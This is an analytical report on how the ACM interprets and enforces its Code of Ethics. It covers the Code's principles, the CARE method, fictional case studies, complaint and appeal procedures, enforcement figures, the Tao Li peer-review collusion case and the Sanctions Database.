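# How the Association for Computing Machinery interprets and enforces its Code of Ethics, and whether the Code works

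## What the Code says and how the ethics committee interprets it

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a New York-based professional society for people who work in computing. It has more than 100,000 members, all of whom agree to follow the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the Code). The Code sets out in general terms what computing professionals owe the public, employers and clients, and one another. ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (the ethics committee) interprets the Code and handles complaints against members.

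### From the 1966 guidelines to the 2018 Code

ACM has had written rules of conduct since 1966, when its governing Council adopted the Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing. ACM's archive also holds the Code of Professional Conduct of 1972 and the texts of 1992 and 2018, which bear the present title. Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues (2017) wrote in *ACM Code of Ethics* that the Code "was initially written in 1992", but this is true only of the version they were then revising.

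*Making a Positive Impact*, the article that opened the latest revision in December 2016, says the 1992 Code replaced rules tied to particular technologies with broad ethical principles and put educating members ahead of monitoring them. The 2018 revision kept that approach. A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, a long-serving member of the ethics committee, released three drafts for comment, and the Council adopted the final text on June 22, 2018.

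The Code has 25 principles in four sections, each principle followed by guidance. Section 1 covers general ethical principles such as honesty, fairness and respect for privacy. Section 2 covers professional work, with principles on matters such as competence, review, risk analysis and security. Section 3 is for leaders, including anyone with influence over a group, and Section 4 covers compliance. The drafters meant the Code to guide everyone in computing, including students, but only ACM members commit themselves to it. The table gives five of the principles and the core of the guidance for each, from a booklet on the Code (ACM, 2018).

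| Principle | Wording | Core of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | "Avoid harm." | Those who build harm into a system on purpose must make sure it is ethically justified. Those who cause it unintentionally must undo or mitigate it. Both must minimize it. |
| 2.8 | Use computing resources "only when authorized or when compelled by the public good" | A system's being open to the public does not by itself amount to authorization. In exceptional circumstances a professional may break into a malicious system to disrupt it, taking extraordinary precautions to spare others. |
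| 3.1 | Ensure that "the public good is the central concern" in all professional work | This holds at every stage, from research and requirements to retirement and disposal. |
| 3.7 | "take special care of systems that become integrated into the infrastructure of society" | Leaders should set fair access policies and keep watching how society uses the system. |
| 4.2 | "Treat violations of the Code as inconsistent with membership in the ACM." | Members who recognize a breach should consider reporting it to ACM. |

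The rule that the public good comes first takes priority over all of these. The 1992 Code warned that its principles might conflict and recommended consideration of fundamentals "rather than reliance on detailed regulations". The 2018 task force added a paramountcy clause, a provision that fixes which obligation has priority. Its members explained in *Making a Positive Impact* that the duty to the public should be "the final arbiter in all professional decisions". The clause became stronger during drafting, as the public good went from "a central concern" in Principle 3.4 to "the central concern" in Principle 3.1. The preamble, however, became weaker. The third draft said that professionals "must always support the public good", whereas the adopted version says that they "should reflect" on the wider effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good".

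The priority rule makes the Code clearer for an employee given a troubling instruction by a superior. *Managing conflicts between ethical principles and job duties* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) compared the Code with those of two British bodies, the computing society BCS and the engineering institution IET, and found that the British codes at best give no guidance on what to do when an employer's orders conflict with the public interest. The BCS code even favours the employer, since members must follow instructions but need only "have due regard" for the public.

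### The committee's duties and the CARE procedure

In *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, Wolf, then the committee's chair, lists its duties as of mid-2024. The committee publicizes and interprets the Code, which includes answering queries from members, companies and ACM's governing bodies. It also runs educational activities, recommends changes to the Code and its enforcement policy, carries out its part in that policy and in ACM's anti-harassment policy, and helps with awards. Three of its members were European and the rest were based in the United States. As far as Wolf knew, only four of the 21 came from industry.

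The committee interprets the Code in its "Ask an Ethicist" column, to which people can send dilemmas from their own work. It has also been preparing a series of twelve supporting articles, the Code Support Documents, since April 2022, but had not yet published it in mid-2024. The fullest interpretations are the case studies, seven on ACM's website and one more in the 2018 booklet. Kirkpatrick, the committee's education coordinator, names himself as their author in *ACM Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*, though one of the seven on the website is by an outside contributor.

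Every case study is fictitious, and ACM attaches a notice that says this and gives their purpose as educational. The case studies are not rulings on complaints, which go through a separate procedure. When an analysis finds a "violation", no real person or company has broken the Code.

The booklet's analyses follow a procedure called CARE (Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate), a set of questions used there mainly for examining a situation that someone else has described. In ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021), the committee rewrote the questions for people who still have a decision to make.

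At the Consider step, the professional works out whom a proposed solution might affect, whose expertise is missing from the project, and what alternatives would serve different people's needs. For each alternative, they think through the main short-term and long-term consequences and ask whether past injustices call for extra attention. In the booklet's example of what goes wrong without this step, a reading app meets its specification by letting people with poor sight enlarge the type, but its instructions for doing so are in a font too small for them to read.

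In the Analyze step, the professional works out which rights each alternative affects, what they owe to each group, and which values conflict. They also identify the technical facts and the principles of the Code that matter most, which may differ between alternatives.

At Review, they look at what limits their choice, such as their own authority and existing policies, and at how others are likely to react. They identify the most compelling alternative and plan how to mitigate any harm they cannot avoid. If they think of a new option, they go back to Consider and ask the earlier questions about it.

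In the Evaluate step, the professional makes the decision by asking which alternative is fairest, whether it helps or hinders the Code's principles, and what the trade-offs are. They also decide how to explain the decision to the people it affects and how to monitor the results.

None of the 2021 questions mentions the public good, so it comes up only if the user judges a principle that includes it to be relevant. *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil* (Gotterbarn and Wolf, 2020), a set of slides for a talk, had included an explicit check for teams at the last step on whether the public good had stayed paramount. A user who works from the 2021 text alone could complete all four steps without applying the Code's only rule of priority.

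### Malware Disruption

The case that strains the Code most involves a deliberate attack. In ACM's *Case Study* on malware disruption, a company named Rogue Services sells web hosting advertised as "cheap, guaranteed uptime, no matter what". Some of its clients are independent online retailers, but most deal in spam and malicious software. The operators of several botnets (networks of hijacked computers) keep their command servers at Rogue because nobody can get them taken down there. Corrupted advertisements link to code on Rogue's machines that infects visitors' computers with ransomware.

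Major internet providers and international organizations repeatedly ask Rogue to intervene, but it refuses, citing its pledge to customers. Foreign governments press the country where Rogue operates, but without success, because that country's laws do not adequately prohibit such hosting. A group of security vendors and government organizations then writes and releases a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to attack Rogue's network. The worm takes Rogue's machines offline and destroys much of the data on them, which harms all of Rogue's clients, including the retailers. The worm contains mechanisms to limit its spread, and no other provider reports any effect. Spam and botnet traffic drops immediately, and new infections with several kinds of ransomware stop.

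The verdict was that Rogue helped its clients cause harm by hosting the malware, which violated Principles 1.1 (contribute to society and human well-being) and 1.2. Rogue was also complicit in breaking Principle 2.8, because it knew that code on its machines was infecting computers without authorization. It violated Principle 3.1 by ignoring the public good.

The worm's creators are harder to judge because they also caused harm on purpose and entered systems without permission. Under Principle 1.2, they had to show that the harm was ethically justified. The committee gives them qualified approval. It finds their aim of shutting down clearly malicious services consistent with Principle 1.1, and treats the limits on the worm's spread as an attempt to minimize unintended harm. But it concedes that the retailers could rightly object to losing their data and that "a better solution" would have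 included more precautions. On Principle 2.8, it acknowledges that the access was unauthorized and destructive, but holds that the choice of target showed a compelling belief that the disruption served the public good.

ACM's booklet starts the story earlier, when the worm is still a prototype and the team must decide whether to use it, and applies each step of CARE to that decision. Under Consider, the team must take into account that the worm could escape to other providers, or fail and alert the criminals. It should also find out whether the retailers know they share a host with criminals. Under Analyze, the team weighs the rights of the malware's victims against the retailers' rights to their data and business. Under Review, ACM notes that Rogue's refusals and its host country's weak laws had left few options. In the evaluation, the committee worries that vigilantes could cite the worm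 as a precedent, and answers that professionals should resort to malicious means only when other approaches have failed.

The booklet also cites a real parallel. In November 2008 the upstream provider of McColo, a hosting firm responsible for a great deal of spam and malware, cut the firm's connection to the internet. This disrupted several of the world's largest botnets without anyone having to write a worm. The committee mentions the contrast but does not ask whether anyone could have disconnected Rogue the same way, although its last-resort condition depends on the answer.

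### Filters, weapons and deceptive buttons

ACM's *Case Study* on malicious inputs to content filters describes Blocker Plus, a program that helps American schools and libraries comply with a law on blocking material harmful to minors. Its makers add machine learning and train the system on input from home and library users. Activist groups exploit the feedback mechanism, and the filter starts to block pages on gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change. The company's leaders see no easy way to correct the model, so they disable the activists' accounts but keep the corrupted model running. They judge that going back to an outdated model, which would miss known bad content, carries more legal and business risk.

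The committee accepts the filter itself as broadly consistent with Principles 1.1 and 2.3 (respect existing rules), since it protects children and follows the law. But it finds that the machine-learning change violates many other principles. The makers did not take the extraordinary care that Principle 2.5 calls for with such systems, and they left the filter open to misuse (2.9). They suppressed legitimate information and discriminated by sexual orientation (1.2 and 1.4), and they told neither users nor the public about the system's limits (1.3, 2.4 and 2.7). Because the filter had become part of schools' infrastructure, they also failed in their duty of stewardship under Principle 3.7. The committee also criticizes the activists, since the feedback form being open to anyone did not entitle them to poison it.

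ACM's *Case Study* on automated weaponry describes a defense contractor, Q Industries, that starts out making bomb-disposal robots and crowd-monitoring drones. After protesters attack its vehicles, Q adds facial recognition, then automatic tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. In secret meetings, governments ask for lethal responses, and Q's leaders agree. Several engineers resign, including some who had warned earlier that a tamperer could replace the tear gas with poison. Knowing that they plan to speak publicly, Q sues them for breach of confidentiality.

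Military work does not in itself break the Code. A government weapons designer asked about this during the revision, and according to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, the drafters changed the wording to clarify that systems must be "consistent with the public good". Q still breaks the Code because its systems threaten free speech and association (1.1), lend themselves to discrimination (1.4), invade bystanders' privacy (1.6) and expose innocent people to pain or death, harm that the committee finds neither minimized nor justified (1.2). Under Principles 1.2, 1.7 (honor confidentiality) and 2.7 (foster public awareness), the engineers were right to speak out. But the committee also calls Q's lawsuit justified and says that under Principle 2.3 the engineers must accept the consequences of breaking their agreements.

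In ACM's *Case Study* on dark UX patterns (interface designs that trick users), a web developer named Stewart receives a client's request to replace a site's buttons with arrows. The left arrow looks like "back" but accepts the default product. The right arrow moves the user to a more expensive category and silently adds a warranty. Red and green text obscures disclaimers for some visually impaired users. Stewart tells his manager that the design will probably mislead people. The manager replies that the client wants it, so the change goes live, and the client's revenue rises.

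The committee finds harm (1.2), deliberately misleading information (1.3), discrimination against disabled users (1.4) and an affront to users' dignity (2.1). It places most of the blame on the client's managers, who knew what the design would do and so failed Principle 3.1. It assigns a smaller share to Stewart and his manager because their firm should have evaluated the change more thoroughly (2.5) and its leaders should have had a policy against deceptive designs (3.4). The analysis omits Principle 2.6, under which a professional's own ethical judgment should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment. That principle makes Stewart's decision to comply after objecting look worse.

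The remaining cases are shorter or less contentious:

- In Medical Implant Risk Analysis, a researcher finds a flaw that lets a nearby device force a heart monitor to reset. The committee praises the maker's openness to outside testing, but sees too little evidence to determine how much risk a hard-coded value in the implant creates.
- Abusive Workplace Behavior concerns a team leader who berates colleagues and strips only women's names from papers. He violates Principles 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 (credit others' work), and his manager must act under 3.3 and 3.4.
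- Linking Public Data Sets appears only in the booklet. A medical researcher wants to publish the code of a tool that links genetic, clinical and social-media records, so that peers can check it for bugs. The committee advises against release, because others could use the tool to re-identify patients, and suggests sharing the code on request under restrictions.
- In 2022 an outside author, Horton, in *Case Study*, added the story of a collaboration tool whose makers knowingly released an editing feature that keyboard users could not operate. She argues that attention to Principles 1.1 to 1.4 and 2.3 would have produced better software at lower cost.

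### Whether the analyses settle conflicts

In several of these cases, including the abusive team leader and the deceptive arrows, the principles all support the same conclusion, so listing them is enough and nobody has to decide which takes priority. Cases where one principle permits what another forbids are a better test of the method.

The data-linking case comes closest to ranking the principles. The principle on peer review (2.4) supports publishing the code, while those on privacy (1.6) and avoiding harm (1.2) weigh against it. The committee decides for privacy but finds a way to keep some of the review. The Blocker Plus analysis does much less to rank the principles. The company's leaders faced a dilemma, because the older model would have let through material that the law required them to block. The committee lists their failures but doesn't say which model they should have run.

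In the Rogue case, the rule that the public good comes first explains how unauthorized access could be permissible at all. But it doesn't settle whether this access was permissible, because the ransomware victims and the retailers who lost their data are both part of the public. That depends on how much damage to bystanders is acceptable, and on this the Code offers only general instructions to minimize harm and take extraordinary precautions.

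Careful readers could therefore disagree about the worm. One could follow the committee and defend its release because the target was malicious, milder measures had failed, and the worm stayed where its creators intended. Another could conclude that the release violated the Code, however good its purpose, because Principle 2.8 allows such attacks only with extraordinary precautions against harming others, the worm destroyed innocent firms' data, and the committee itself thought more precautions were necessary. The website analysis contains no ruling on whether the release violated the Code.

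The committee's reading of the case of Q's engineers can be disputed in a similar way. It cites Principle 1.7 to support the engineers' decision to go public, but the guidance to that principle permits disclosure of confidential evidence only "to appropriate authorities". A strict reader could conclude that the engineers should have gone to a regulator instead. Their duty to accept responsibility under Principle 2.3 also does not imply that Q was justified in suing them.

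The committee's own texts also differ. In the booklet, the committee describes the Blocker Plus makers' suppression of information and their discrimination as "raising concerns" under Principles 1.2 and 1.4, but on the website it says the same conduct "violates" both. The website version adds facts about the leaders' later decisions, which explain some of its extra charges but not the change from "raising concerns" to "violates".

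The drafters expected disagreement of this sort and defended it. The preamble describes the Code as a basis for making decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Gotterbarn and colleagues explained why "should" appeared 76 times in the third draft and "must" only three. If two principles both used "must" and a situation made it impossible to obey both, a professional would break the Code whatever they did, even if their choice was ethically sound. With "should", the professional can put one principle ahead of the other, and it is up to them to explain openly why. When respondents objected that "the public good" was so vague as to be meaningless, the drafters replied that a code for a worldwide profession needs a broad term, and that people share a notion of good even where they differ over particular situations.

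This is a persuasive defense of the Code as a guide. A security team that worked through CARE before releasing the worm would have noticed the retailers and had reason to protect their data, whichever principle it ranked highest. The defense fits less well with the website's case studies, in which Principle 2.5 "mandates" care that the Code's guidance says "should" be taken, and departures from a "should" become violations. It also leaves a problem with discipline, because the preamble makes the Code a basis for remediation when violations occur. A member who plans to break into a malicious system for the public's sake has good reason to want to know beforehand whether ACM would consider that a violation.

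## How a complaint is decided

Whether ACM would treat such an attack as a violation depends on who decides the complaint and what rules they follow. ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures cover every step from the complaint form to the final appeal, but they predate an update of the enforcement policy that Wolf lists as finished in March 2024. Two changes are known. Subcommittees of the ethics committee now decide complaints, and a new Appeals Committee hears the appeals that ACM's President used to decide alone. ACM may have changed other steps too.

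The table gives the 2022 steps, with the current form of appeal in the last row. "Chair" means the chair of the ethics committee.

| Step | Who decides | Test and majority | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Chair | Chair's "sole discretion" | Complainant and respondent |
| Offer of remediation | Chair, after consulting the chief executive; the respondent must accept | None | Complainant, if the respondent accepts |
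| Finding after the inquiry | Chair, after consulting the chief executive | No stated standard of proof | Complainant and respondent |
| Panel hearing | Three Council members | More likely than not; two votes of three | As for a Council hearing |
| Council hearing | Council, without the President | More likely than not; three-fourths of all Council members | Complainant, respondent, chief executive, chair and President |
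| Appeal in 2022 | President | Review of the whole record | Respondent, chief executive and chair; complainant and earlier decision-makers where applicable |
| Appeal now | Appeals Committee | Review of the whole record, but only with new material or substantive information | Respondent, chief executive and chair; complainant if the outcome changes |

### From filing to finding

An invented complaint shows how the steps fit together. Novak reviews papers for a conference run by another society. She discovers that the conference's program chair, Hale, pushed through a paper from a company he partly owns without disclosing his stake. Hale is an ACM member, and Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) gives conflicts of interest at non-ACM venues as an example of a Code violation.

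Novak fills in ACM's form, describing the facts in as much detail as she can and naming the principles she thinks Hale violated, such as 1.3 (be honest and trustworthy). She must normally file within 180 days of the violation, even if she learned of it later. The chair may accept a late complaint, and may also open a case when nobody has complained.

At the initial review, the chair ordinarily drops a complaint that contains too few facts to investigate or that someone seems to have filed in bad faith. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM also dismisses complaints that appear intended to settle a personal disagreement. Hale receives a copy of the complaint whatever the chair decides. The 2022 text doesn't provide for removing Novak's name from it, so she has to assume that he will find out who accused him.

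The chair can offer Hale remediation at any point, for instance in return for a promise to declare his interests in future. If he accepts, the case closes without a finding that he did anything wrong. Novak learns of the outcome but has no say in it.

Otherwise the case goes to a preliminary inquiry, and the chief executive can appoint ACM staff or ethics committee members to conduct it. They may interview Novak, Hale and other witnesses, review documents, and consult experts who are ACM members. All of these steps are optional in the 2022 text, so the investigators could in theory report without hearing from Hale. They recommend in writing whether the complaint should go to a full hearing. ACM tries to complete the inquiry within six months.

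The chair then decides whether Hale violated the Code. If not, the case is over. If so, the chair recommends a penalty, and Hale and Novak both receive the investigators' report and the evidence behind it.

By 2024 more people took part in this work. Wolf reports that members of the ethics committee serve on ad hoc subcommittees that "investigate and decide" complaints under the Code and ACM's harassment policy. The report lists one dated committee meeting in the year to June 2024 and "dozens" of meetings on complaints. The chair still has much influence because he leads every case subcommittee. The *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* also generally let a committee's chair choose the members of its subcommittees, subject to the President's approval.

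### The hearing

Under the 2022 rules, Hale could reject the recommended penalty and have a hearing before the Council, normally at one of its next two regular meetings. The chair could instead offer him a hearing before three Council members chosen at random, but he could refuse that offer.

The chief executive or a delegate presents ACM's side at the hearing. Novak is not a party and takes part only if one side calls her as a witness. The two sides exchange witness names and documents at least 30 days before the hearing. The Vice President runs the hearing in private and may exclude evidence for good reason, with 15 days' notice. The President attends but takes no part, in case Hale appeals.

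The Council votes by secret ballot. It first decides whether Hale more likely than not did what the complaint alleges, which is the usual standard of proof in American civil cases. Before it can impose a penalty, it must also find that the violation shows "lack of integrity or other reasonable cause for remedial action". If it does, it chooses the penalty, taking the chair's recommendation into account.

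Each decision needs the votes of three-fourths of all Council members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. A panel needs only two votes. Suppose 20 Council members can vote and 12 of them think Hale violated the Code. The full Council could not find against him, because that would take at least 15 votes. A panel drawn at random from the same 20 would find against him about two times in three. If Hale chose the panel because it was quicker or involved fewer people, he would give up a good deal of protection.

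### Penalties

The 2022 penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. They include counseling, community service, suspension from ACM, and bans on attending conferences, volunteering, or publishing in some or all ACM publications. The list is not exhaustive. In a post about sanctions under ACM's various policies, SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, also lists loss of an advanced membership grade and ineligibility for awards. Some bans last for life. A person banned from attending a conference can still write a paper for it, but a co-author has to present it.

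The 2022 text does not tie particular penalties to particular kinds of violation, so Hale could face anything from a letter to expulsion. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations*, by contrast, grades offenses by level. One level brings a one-year ban on contributing to any ACM venue, and the next covers misconduct that was intentional or repeated. An author who breaks the publishing rules can therefore estimate the penalty in advance.

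### Appeals

In 2022 Hale had 30 days to appeal against the chair's finding or the Council's to the President, whose decision was final. The text did not explain how an appeal against the chair's finding fitted with his right to a hearing, or whether losing that appeal would end the case.

ACM's Appeals Committee has kept the 30-day deadline and the 60-day target for decisions, and its decisions are also final. Sanctioned people can challenge both the finding and the sanction, but they must submit new material or substantive information that might lead to a different decision. The 2022 text did not include this condition. A committee, rather than one person, would now judge Hale's appeal, but he could not appeal just by asking for another review of the same record.

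Novak has no equivalent right of appeal. The 2022 text provides for appeals only by the respondent, and the Appeals Committee's charter mentions only people who have been sanctioned. If Hale's conference had been one of ACM's own, Novak could have used the publishing rules, which allow "all claimants and the accused" to appeal to the same committee (ACM, 2025). The publishing rules also give complainants more privacy. According to ACM's *Submitting and Investigating Claims*, claimants must identify themselves to ACM, but ACM keeps their identity from the accused. Anyone may file a claim, whether or not they are a member.

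Complainants can appeal in publishing cases but not in Code cases. One possible justification is that a Code case is between ACM and the respondent. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM can act only on violations of its policies and cannot redress harm to individuals. But this applies just as much to publishing cases.

### Complaints that ACM can decline

The 2022 procedure covers complaints against members of ACM and its special interest groups. Its definition of a member excludes ACM award recipients who belong to neither, although the Bylaws require them to commit to the Code too. If Hale were not a member, Novak would normally have no case under the Code. ACM's *Code of Conduct* for events is broader, since it allows sanctions for harassment by non-members too.

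ACM may also use the Code procedure for complaints made under its other policies. A non-member accused in such a complaint does not have the rights that the procedure gives members. According to Wolf, the ethics committee has been exploring since June 2023 whether to apply the Code to non-members. The 2022 text does not explain what happens if a member resigns during a case.

Even when the respondent is a member, the chair and the chief executive may decline any complaint, including disputes in which another organization has "a more substantial interest" and those already under legal action or government investigation. ACM may also wait until the other body has finished. It could well wait in Hale's case, since the society that ran the conference has more at stake. If a case may involve a crime, ACM can inform the authorities and suspend its own work. Novak could later ask ACM to resume,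 whether or not the authorities had punished Hale. Complaints about plagiarism or harassment are ordinarily handled first under ACM's policies on those subjects.

A volunteer committee that cannot compel anyone to testify has good reason to let a court or an employer go first. But the exceptions are most likely to affect the cases that matter most to the public. When faulty software injures people, lawsuits and official investigations often follow, and the injuries may come to light long after the 180 days have passed. ACM can still take such a case, but only if the chair and the chief executive choose to.

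### Discretion and secrecy

Under the 2022 rules, the chair could open a case, dismiss it, settle it, find a violation and recommend the penalty. The chief executive, a paid employee, advised on several of these decisions, controlled the inquiry, presented ACM's side at the hearing and oversaw the penalty. The Bylaws also make the chief executive a non-voting member of the Council that hears the case.

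The conflict-of-interest rules partly limit this power. They exclude anyone with a personal or financial relationship to either party, and may exclude anyone with personal knowledge of the conduct. So a chair who had witnessed Hale's behavior and opened the case would probably have to step aside, and the President would appoint another committee member. But the rules rely on people to declare their own conflicts, and Hale has no formal way to challenge someone who doesn't declare one.

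Threatening or punishing someone who reports a suspected violation in good faith breaks the Code, and Novak could file a new complaint if it happened. But the same chair would consider that complaint, and the procedure would not apply to an employer or colleague who was not a member.

ACM expects everyone involved to keep the case confidential, and a breach may itself count as a violation of the Code. They may consult a lawyer at their own expense and talk to immediate family who agree to keep it confidential. When the case ends, participants are supposed to destroy their documents, while ACM keeps the key records for seven years. SIGCHI says that organizers who enforce bans by checking names in ACM's restricted database are not told what the violation was or how long the ban lasts.

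ACM itself has more freedom to disclose. The chief executive may share information when ACM's business requires it, and ACM may release information for safety or security reasons or announce the result of a Council vote. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reported one such result in 2021, when the Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering.

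There is a good argument for secrecy while a case is open. ACM's disclosure committee wrote in Communications of the ACM that the mere suspicion of an investigation had damaged accused people professionally, so publicity could punish someone whom the Council would later clear. The argument is weaker once a case is over. If ACM dismissed her complaint, Novak would risk a complaint against herself by criticizing the decision in public. Other members also cannot learn from past decisions what ACM counts as a violation, although the Code's preamble praises ethical decision-making that is "accountable to and transparent to all stakeholders".

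The 2022 safeguards mainly protect respondents who contest a finding. ACM could expel such a member only after a hearing and a vote that was hard to win, unless the member had agreed to a panel. But the chair could dismiss a complaint alone, and the complainant could not appeal. The procedure was therefore more likely to let a violation pass than to expel an innocent member. The subcommittees may have reduced the risk of missing a violation, but the Appeals Committee has not, because its charter provides only for appeals by people ACM has sanctioned.

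## What enforcement has produced and what ACM discloses

ACM has received 5 to 10 complaints a year under the Code since 2018, according to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM by ACM's disclosure committee. That is less than one complaint for every 10,000 members. The Council set up the committee in June 2021 to consider how much ACM should reveal about violations. The article's text and table give different figures for how many complaints ACM investigates.

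| Rules | Complaints a year (text) | Fit to investigate (text) | Investigations a year (table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications policies | About 100 | About 35 | 20–30 |
| Harassment policy | 10–15 | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| The Code | 5–10 | 2–5 | 5–10 |

If the table is right, ACM investigates every Code complaint, which doesn't fit its practice of dismissing weak ones. The most likely explanation is that someone entered the number of complaints in the investigations column. At the lower rate, ACM would have opened between 9 and 24 Code investigations from mid-2018 to March 2023. No later count appears to be public. The "dozens" of meetings that Wolf reported for the year to June 2024 also covered harassment complaints, and he gave no number of cases.

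The Publications Board, which judges plagiarism and other publishing offenses under separate rules, releases much fuller figures. According to ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, the board received 376 complaints in fiscal years 2017 to 2025. It dismissed 95 without an investigation, resolved 183, and still had 98 open, 71 of them from 2025. It upheld 115 of the resolved complaints, or 63%. New complaints rose from 15 in 2017 to 82 in 2025, but no year reached the "approximately 100" that the disclosure committee reported, so ACM's published figures are inconsistent here too.

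Of the 82 complaints in 2025, 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review. The board describes some of its cases without naming the people involved. One reviewer received a five-year ban for repeatedly telling authors to cite the reviewer's own papers without disclosing whose they were. A professor received a one-year ban for failing to oversee a paper whose student authors had generated the citations with AI tools and not checked them. The longest ban, 25 years, went to the main offender in a scheme in which conference organizers added citations of their own work to other people's papers. The scheme and related padding of citations affected more than 100 papers.

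The Code has no comparable set of examples, and only one case is known in any detail.

### The Tao Li case

In June 2019 Huixiang Chen, a 30-year-old graduate student at the University of Florida, died by suicide. WUFT, the university's public broadcaster, reported in *Family Of UF Graduate Student Who Died By Suicide Files Legal Claim* (2021) that he left notes accusing his supervisor, Tao Li, of abusive behavior and academic misconduct. Chen had said that Li pressured him to submit false data in a paper under both their names for that year's International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), which ACM sponsored jointly with IEEE, the engineering society.

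The same month, researchers in the field asked both societies to look into rumors of bullying and interference with peer review. Two inquiries found nothing. ACM staff conducted one with the ethics committee and the Publications Board's plagiarism committee, and people from the conference's leadership conducted the other, interviewing reviewers. *Outcome of Investigation on ISCA 2019 Paper*, a notice from SIGARCH, ACM's special interest group on computer architecture, reports that the leadership's inquiry found "no evidence of misconduct as part of the paper review process".

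In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted reviewers' comments and other confidential records from the conference. ACM also learned of a witness whom the first investigators had not interviewed. ACM formed a joint committee with a representative of IEEE and hired a law firm and professional investigators. According to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), the investigators approached about 75 program committee members, interviewed about 20 people in depth, examined several devices and spent more than 800 hours on the evidence.

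The Publications Board considered the results in October 2020. It found "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores and had colluded to support a paper. That standard is stricter than the one for Code hearings. The Board also found that an ISCA author had coerced a co-author into going ahead with a submission despite the co-author's repeated doubts about its results. Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing and reviewing. Some of those penalized appealed, but ACM's President upheld the decisions. The February 2021 announcement did not name anyone.

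The joint committee then filed a complaint against Li under the Code, with the investigators' report as evidence. Communications of the ACM reported that dozens of messages showed Li had told Chen who was reviewing the ISCA paper and how they had scored it. Li had Chen draft supportive comments and passed them to reviewers, who posted Chen's text in two instances. Li also coerced Chen into publishing after Chen warned that the work contained incorrect or falsified results. For ASPLOS 2017, a conference on computer architecture and related fields, Li gave students his reviewer login so they could download confidential drafts. The ethics committee concluded that he had undermined peer review at three or more conferences and had tried to thwart the investigation with theories he knew were false.

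On the committee's recommendation, the Council voted unanimously on June 11, 2021 to revoke Li's membership. ACM excluded him from all its activities and banned him from publishing with it until 2036. The publishing ban was probably the 15-year ban that the Publications Board had already imposed on an unnamed person. If so, the case under the Code added the loss of membership, the exclusion from ACM's other activities and the publication of Li's name.

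One university investigation found too little evidence to confirm that Li had mistreated Chen, and another student of Li's told the university that he was "just a normal professor". A second found that Li had destroyed documents. A third was still open in August 2021, four months after Li submitted his resignation. Li told WUFT that Chen could have complained or withdrawn the paper at any point, and that he was not responsible for Chen's death. He had also accused Chen's friends of "maliciously" spreading false information, according to Times Higher Education's *Florida professor quits after graduate assistant's suicide* (2021). ACM's finding of coercion concerned the paper, and ACM did not announce any finding about why Chen died.

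Two years passed between the first complaints and the expulsion, and the case might never have reopened without the blogger. The evidence that the first inquiries missed came from a leak and from investigators who knew how to search people's devices. Few complainants can count on either. Professional help is also expensive. ACM spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022, according to Communications of the ACM, which did not break the sum down by policy.

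Li was part of a collusion ring, a group of researchers who secretly help each other's papers through peer review. ACM sanctioned other members and notified some of their employers, but it publicly named only Li. Researchers who had submitted to the same conferences could not learn from ACM who else had taken part.

### The Sanctions Database

ACM keeps the names of the other members in its Sanctions Database, originally called the Violations Database. Conference and program chairs, journal editors-in-chief, heads of ACM's special interest groups and boards, and ACM's two top executives can search it. They use it to check people who want to take part in ACM's activities, including authors, conference attendees, editors, volunteer leaders and award candidates.

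SIGCHI explained in 2021 that when a search finds someone with an active sanction, the searcher sees only a message that ACM will reply within 48 hours. An ACM official called the Advocate then checks that the search found the right person and may ask for more details about the role. SIGCHI also tells its conference chairs to warn invited volunteers that a check will follow, so that anyone with a sanction can decline first.

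Users searched the database almost 400,000 times in its first year or so, and no search found anyone trying to take a role that a sanction barred them from. The disclosure committee saw this as "good evidence that voluntary compliance works". The strength of that evidence depends on how many people the database lists, and ACM has not published that number.

As a rough calculation, suppose the searches covered 400,000 different people out of the 4 million whom ACM says its policies affect each year, giving each person a one-in-ten chance of being checked. If 50 people were banned but otherwise behaved like everyone else, the searches should have found about five of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.5%. If only five people were banned, the chance of finding none would be 59%.

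The larger number looks more realistic because the Publications Board upheld 80 of the complaints it received in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. Some would have led only to a warning, but a single case can lead to bans on several people. Researchers are also more likely to be checked than most of the 4 million, many of whom only use ACM's digital library. ACM is therefore probably right that most banned people stay away.

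But when no one checks, a violation looks the same as compliance. In ACM's online discussion of its disclosure plans, a member was told that a few conferences and special interest groups might not yet have a process for checking people. SIGCHI said in 2021 that reviewers were much harder to monitor than other volunteers. Someone who declines an invitation because a search would expose them is complying under threat of discovery, which is a weaker result than "voluntary compliance" suggests. Their refusal also doesn't show how they behave outside ACM.

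ACM told its members little about the database when introducing it. Strohmayer (2022), in *Where Is the Transparency of the New ACM Violations Database?*, welcomed the system but objected to how ACM had developed it. She had studied similar databases that sex workers use to warn each other about dangerous people, and had experienced harassment in the SIGCHI community herself. When she offered to help, she was told that ACM had its own lawyers. SIGCHI's president told Strohmayer that she had also learned of the database only about a month before its announcement. ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, took almost three months to answer Strohmayer's questions, and replied after a magazine had sent her the article before publication. Hanson blamed the delay on technical problems with email, and Strohmayer described their later conversation as constructive.

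### The proposal to disclose more

The disclosure committee, chaired by Wolf, published a proposal, Draft 2, in March 2023. *Report from the ACM Disclosure Committee*, by the leaders of SIGARCH, the computer architecture group, attributed much of the proposed change to activism by the group's members and by CARES, a network of volunteers who support people affected by misconduct.

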